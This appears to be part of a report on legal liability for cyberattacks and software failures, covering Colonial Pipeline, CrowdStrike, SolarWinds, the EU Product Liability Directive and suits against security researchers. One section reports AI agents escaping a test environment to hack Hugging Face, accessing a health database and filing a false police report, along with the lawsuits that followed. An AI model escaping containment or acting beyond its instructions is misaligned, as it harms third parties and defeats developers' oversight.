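Drivers sued Colonial Pipeline because petrol became more expensive while the pipeline was shut after the attack, and a federal court in Georgia dismissed their case in June 2022. According to Privacy World's *Federal Court Dismisses Colonial Pipeline Cybersecurity Litigation* (2022), the court found no statute or earlier decision that gave Colonial a duty to keep operating for people who bought their fuel from someone else. It agreed with Colonial that the company was not a public utility. It also held that breaking industry standards doesn't by itself prove that a duty existed, so the case ended before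 the plaintiffs could argue about the unused VPN account.

A month later the same court dismissed a claim by EZ Mart, a North Carolina petrol station that wanted to represent more than 11,000 others, according to *Ga. Judge Axes Gas Station's Class Suit Over Pipeline Hack* (Manins, 2022). Bloomberg Law's *Colonial Pipeline Beats Gas Station's Ransomware Shutdown Claims* (2022) reports that EZ Mart alleged Colonial had stopped the pipeline because it wasn't sure it could bill customers accurately, not because the attackers had reached its machinery. The allegation matters for understanding how an attack on an office network can stop a pipeline, but there was no trial to test the evidence for it. No appeals court seems to have revived either case.

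Colonial argued that it could have no duty to prevent "economic ripple effects", according to Privacy World's *Colonial Pipeline Data Breach Litigations* (2021). The argument has some merit, since a duty to every driver on the East Coast might bankrupt any operator. But without such a duty, the more widely an operator's failure spreads, the smaller the share of the damage it has to pay for.

Georgia's law has since become more favourable to people whose personal data was stolen. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a claim against Paradies, an airport retailer, over a ransomware attack. The lower court had dismissed the claim because the plaintiff hadn't shown that Paradies could have foreseen the attack. The appeals court still repeated a warning that traditional negligence law is "a rather blunt instrument" for such disputes, according to Justia's *Carlos Ramirez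 v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023). In October 2025 a state appeals court also found that a foreseeable breach can create a duty to protect personal data, as Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal* (2025) reports. Both decisions concern data that an organisation held about the plaintiffs, and neither gives people a right to services such as fuel or water.

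Even plaintiffs who were owed a recognised duty have to prove an injury. Attackers took personal details of about 26,000 customers of Bitcoin Depot, a cryptocurrency machine operator, and the company allegedly waited more than a year to begin telling them, according to Orrick's *Court rules ‘speculative’ identity theft risk insufficient for standing* (2026). In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over the breach because the plaintiff had not properly described an actual injury, as Maatman, Bjork and Garippo explain in *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue* (2026). The judge found the risk of future identity theft too speculative.

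Proving causation can be just as hard after an attack on industrial equipment, because the evidence often disappears. The attackers in Poland, for example, erased most of the records of how they got in. A plaintiff who can't identify the weakness the attackers used can hardly prove that fixing it would have prevented the attack.

Claims against water utilities face further obstacles. In 1928 New York's highest court dismissed a claim against the Rensselaer Water Company, whose mains allegedly had too little pressure to stop a fire that destroyed a warehouse. The company had promised the city an adequate supply, but the court held that this gave individual residents no right to damages. Many American utilities also belong to cities or counties, which have some immunity from lawsuits. States have partly lifted this immunity, with exceptions and limits that vary widely. Minnesota, where the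 July 2026 attacks began, caps a municipality's total payment at $1.5 million per incident.

With that cap, the water plant in the example would expect to pay at most $30,000 a year in damages (2% of $1.5 million), while the precaution costs $150,000. The town would be negligent by Hand's formula and would still save money by skipping the precaution.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed more than eight million Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved, but the lawsuits that followed have tested who pays when a software company's mistake disrupts airlines.

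Delta, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, says it lost more than $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let it proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The trespass claim is unusual because it treats a security supplier somewhat like a hacker. Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway.

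The judge was much less receptive to Delta's attempts to get around the economic loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes her as saying two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have written a different contract. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to single-digit millions, less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Delta's best hope is probably the gross negligence claim, since Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse it.

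CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computers. Delta needed five days, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. If a jury accepts the argument, owners of legacy systems could win less compensation than others because their old equipment made the damage worse. According to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter ending in April 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence, and no later ruling seems to be public.

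Delayed passengers also sued CrowdStrike. According to a statement from CrowdStrike, the court ruled that a federal law on airline services blocked their claims even though CrowdStrike isn't an airline. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the ruling in a one-word decision. The passengers asked the full court to reconsider, Chiem (2026) reports in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*. CrowdStrike's shareholders also lost their lawsuit, partly because they couldn't show a plausible motive for fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

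Some victims have received compensation without a judgment. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United's cyber insurer refuses to pay because, it says, third parties have already covered the airline's losses. Still, CrowdStrike reported only $18 million in expenses from the outage, after insurance, for the three months to April 2026, or about 1.3% of its revenue. Software makers may have learned from the outage to test their updates, but the lawsuits so far have given them little financial reason to do so.

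### Investors, federal buyers and insurers

Some plaintiffs avoid the obstacles to negligence claims by suing on other legal grounds. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. Russian spies had hidden a backdoor, discovered in 2020, in updates to the company's network-management software. The SEC accused SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security before the attack and about the attack itself.

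In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the argument that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls. A narrow fraud claim about some of the company's statements survived, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). In November 2025 the SEC announced that it was dropping the rest of the case in a way that prevents it from suing again (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). Tannenbaum and Rudawski's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) describes this as an abrupt end to a closely watched dispute. Investor law still punishes false statements about security, which helps customers somewhat, but a company with poor security can comply by promising very little.

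The False Claims Act has been more useful against insecure products. It punishes anyone who knowingly charges the US government for something that doesn't meet its requirements, and it lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws and lacked an adequate programme to find and fix them. A former Illumina manager brought the case and received $1.9 million. Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019 over flaws in its video surveillance software.

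Neither settlement required proof that anyone had broken into the products. The government complained that it had paid for security it didn't get. Insiders also know about flaws long before customers do, so rewarding whistleblowers is a sensible way to find those flaws. But Illumina admitted no liability, and the law protects only federal money, so it might cover a PLC that a town bought with a federal grant but usually not one that the town paid for itself.

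Victims often claim on their own insurance instead. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion after the NotPetya malware disabled about 40,000 of its computers. Its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action", and governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, reasoning in part that the exclusion was meant for traditional warfare. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

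Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies, such as those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A utility's claim may now depend on who attacked it, and that can stay uncertain for months, as it has with the July attacks on American water systems.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the buyer receives it on a device or over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The maker can't avoid liability with a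 licence disclaimer.

A product can be defective because it lacks a security update. Under the 1985 directive that this one replaces, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. That defence no longer works if the maker controlled the updates and failed to supply one that was needed for safety. But the maker isn't liable if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. The town's water plant has to wait for an outage to install an update, which could take months, and a resident poisoned in that time might have to sue the town instead of the maker.

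The directive also deals with hackers. A maker can't reduce what it owes by pointing out that a third party exploited the flaw.

Which losses count is a much narrower matter. Suppose an attacker exploits an unpatched flaw in a PLC sold in 2027.

| Loss | Can the victim recover it from the PLC maker under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A resident falls ill from the water | Yes |
| Flooding ruins a resident's furniture | Yes |
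| The town has to replace its pumps | No, because only natural persons can claim |
| A café closes for two days without water | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A resident pays more for bottled water | No, for the same reason |

National law or a contract may still cover some of the losses marked "No". But the directive is strict about injury, the rarest harm from known attacks on infrastructure, which have mostly cost money and interrupted services. It still gives makers of safety equipment, such as the controllers that Triton attacked, a strong reason to supply updates.

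The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product was sold, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If a PLC runs for 15 years, someone harmed by it in the last five will usually be unable to claim under the directive. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so the directive does little about the equipment in use today.

### When an AI model carries out the attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still legally unsettled.

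Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, has not sued, and its chief executive said he had no plans to, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). In September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group bases its right to sue on having had to divert work to the incident. It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in knowingly or through "willful blindness", in part by switching off the agents' safeguards and giving them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It wants an injunction that would restrict how OpenAI develops its models.

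In November, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents in which agents acted without instructions, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of the incidents in its opening involved industrial equipment.

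California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is the most serious of the three. It is the first by a state over these attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, and other attorneys general are investigating. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. One of the complaint's two claims is public nuisance, an old doctrine for conduct that harms a community. The state counts the risk to critical infrastructure as part of the nuisance, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major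 AI developer has found.

Public nuisance claims did not help the drivers who sued Colonial. A state has an easier task because it doesn't have to show a special injury of its own. The penalties would be small, though. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. The state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct, and an injunction could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties. No court seems to have decided any of the three cases yet.

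The plaintiffs in all three California cases benefit from a state law signed in 2025, which stops defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted on its own. Defendants can still raise other defences, for instance that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

Attacks on infrastructure would more likely come from people who use a model deliberately, as the intruder in Monterrey did. Such intruders are liable but usually anonymous or abroad. A developer would argue that someone else's crime caused the harm, while a victim could respond by citing developers' own public warnings. A court might then apply Hand's formula to the safeguards. OpenAI's Astra model still complies with some requests designed to trick it, and a court could ask how much it would have cost the developer to make it refuse more of them. The court would also have to decide whether a model counts as a product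 under American law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit that treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product to proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's suicide, and no American court seems to have ruled on a developer's liability for an attack by one of its users.

Testing companies could also become defendants. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of its models internet access during a test.

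Liability works best against companies that are easy to find and have money. It can do little about copies of a free tool such as ARTEX. If American developers become liable for misuse, attackers have one more reason to use open models, and victims are left with claims against utilities and equipment makers. Insurance may not cover the losses either. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups, Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

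### Lawsuits against people who find flaws

The law can also slow repairs. In 2022 a Polish workshop hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector because trains it had serviced would not start. The researchers analysed the software and reported code that disabled a train after it had stood for some time at one of several locations, which matched the workshops of the manufacturer's competitors. They also found a hidden combination of controls that unlocked the train. Under the definition used for PLCs, that code would be a backdoor installed by the manufacturer.

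The manufacturer, Newag, denied responsibility and suggested that hackers had tampered with the trains. It sued the workshop and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. No final judgment seems to be public. Even if Newag loses, workshops that investigate why a train won't start will have to budget for legal costs as well as engineering.

American transport agencies and cities have also taken legal action over the disclosure of security problems. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order that stopped three students from giving a talk about flaws in its tickets. In 2024 the mayor of Columbus, Ohio, said that data stolen from the city was useless to the thieves. A researcher then showed journalists that the data was readable, and the city sued the researcher.

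Since then US law has become somewhat safer for researchers. The Supreme Court narrowed the main anti-hacking law in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. An exemption from copyright law, last renewed in 2024, lets researchers bypass digital locks on devices they have lawfully acquired. But the Justice Department's policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the copyright exemption doesn't shield researchers from liability under other laws.

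In 2023 Belgium made it legal, under conditions, to look for security flaws without the owner's permission. The finder must report them promptly to the owner and the national cyber security centre, and may do no more than is necessary to prove the flaw exists. Portugal adopted a similar protection in 2025. Rules like these could matter more as AI makes flaws easier to find. A volunteer could have an AI agent check every water controller exposed to the internet for factory passwords, but logging in to even one of them would probably be a crime in most countries. There are good reasons to forbid this on live equipment, since an unexpected message can stop a pump. The case for legally protecting tests on a spare controller is much stronger.

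### Lawyers and breach reports

After an attack, the victim's lawyers often hire and direct the technical investigators, so that the findings count as confidential legal advice and plaintiffs can't demand them. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report anyway, partly because the bank already had a contract with the same firm for ordinary security work. Courts made similar orders in two other cases in 2021.

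Lawyers responded by having investigators write less down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to produce a final report or to leave out recommendations, and restrict what victims share with insurers and the authorities. This leaves the victim with less to learn from and keeps the lessons from other operators.

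Colonial's investigators at least told Congress about the unused VPN account. The best public report on an attack on small energy sites came from CERT Polska, a public body that was not defending a lawsuit. If the wind farms' lawyers had instructed a private company to investigate instead, other operators might never have learned that the attackers had crossed a private mobile network.

### Should software makers pay?

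The main argument for holding manufacturers liable is that a small town can't inspect the code in its programmable logic controllers or negotiate the licence. The US government accepted this argument in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which proposed a law to stop manufacturers from disclaiming all liability while protecting those that follow secure development practices. Congress has not passed such a law.

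Liability could also lead companies to hide what they know. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders expected the SEC's case to discourage security chiefs from documenting vulnerabilities. This concern is reasonable where liability depends on fault, because an internal memo listing unpatched flaws is then strong evidence for the plaintiff. It applies less to the EU's approach, because a maker that must pay for a defect whether or not it knew about it gains less by avoiding the memo and more by fixing the flaw. The maker could still keep quiet about a flaw and hope that nobody traces an accident to it, so liability works better alongside a duty to report, such as the one in the Cyber Resilience Act.

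The other common objection is that nobody would maintain software unpaid, as one person did with XZ Utils, if they could lose their house over each failure. The EU directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, and makes a company that builds it into a product liable for damage caused by its defects. A PLC maker that uses OpenSSL would then have a financial reason to help maintain it. The exemption is less clear for projects that also sell support, and some may stop selling it to avoid liability.

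Given these limits, the argument for holding software companies strictly liable seems the stronger one, at least for products that can injure people. There is little evidence of how well strict liability would work, because hardly any software maker has had to pay under such a rule. Higher costs could also lead makers to stop selling to small utilities or to charge them more.

Even a good liability rule comes late for equipment already in place. Nobody can collect damages from a manufacturer that has closed, and Delta has been waiting since October 2024 for a trial over a five-day outage. The threat of liability can work faster than a judgment if it changes what insurers require. An insurer that refuses to cover a utility with an exposed controller could get the utility to disconnect the controller's modem by the next renewal date.
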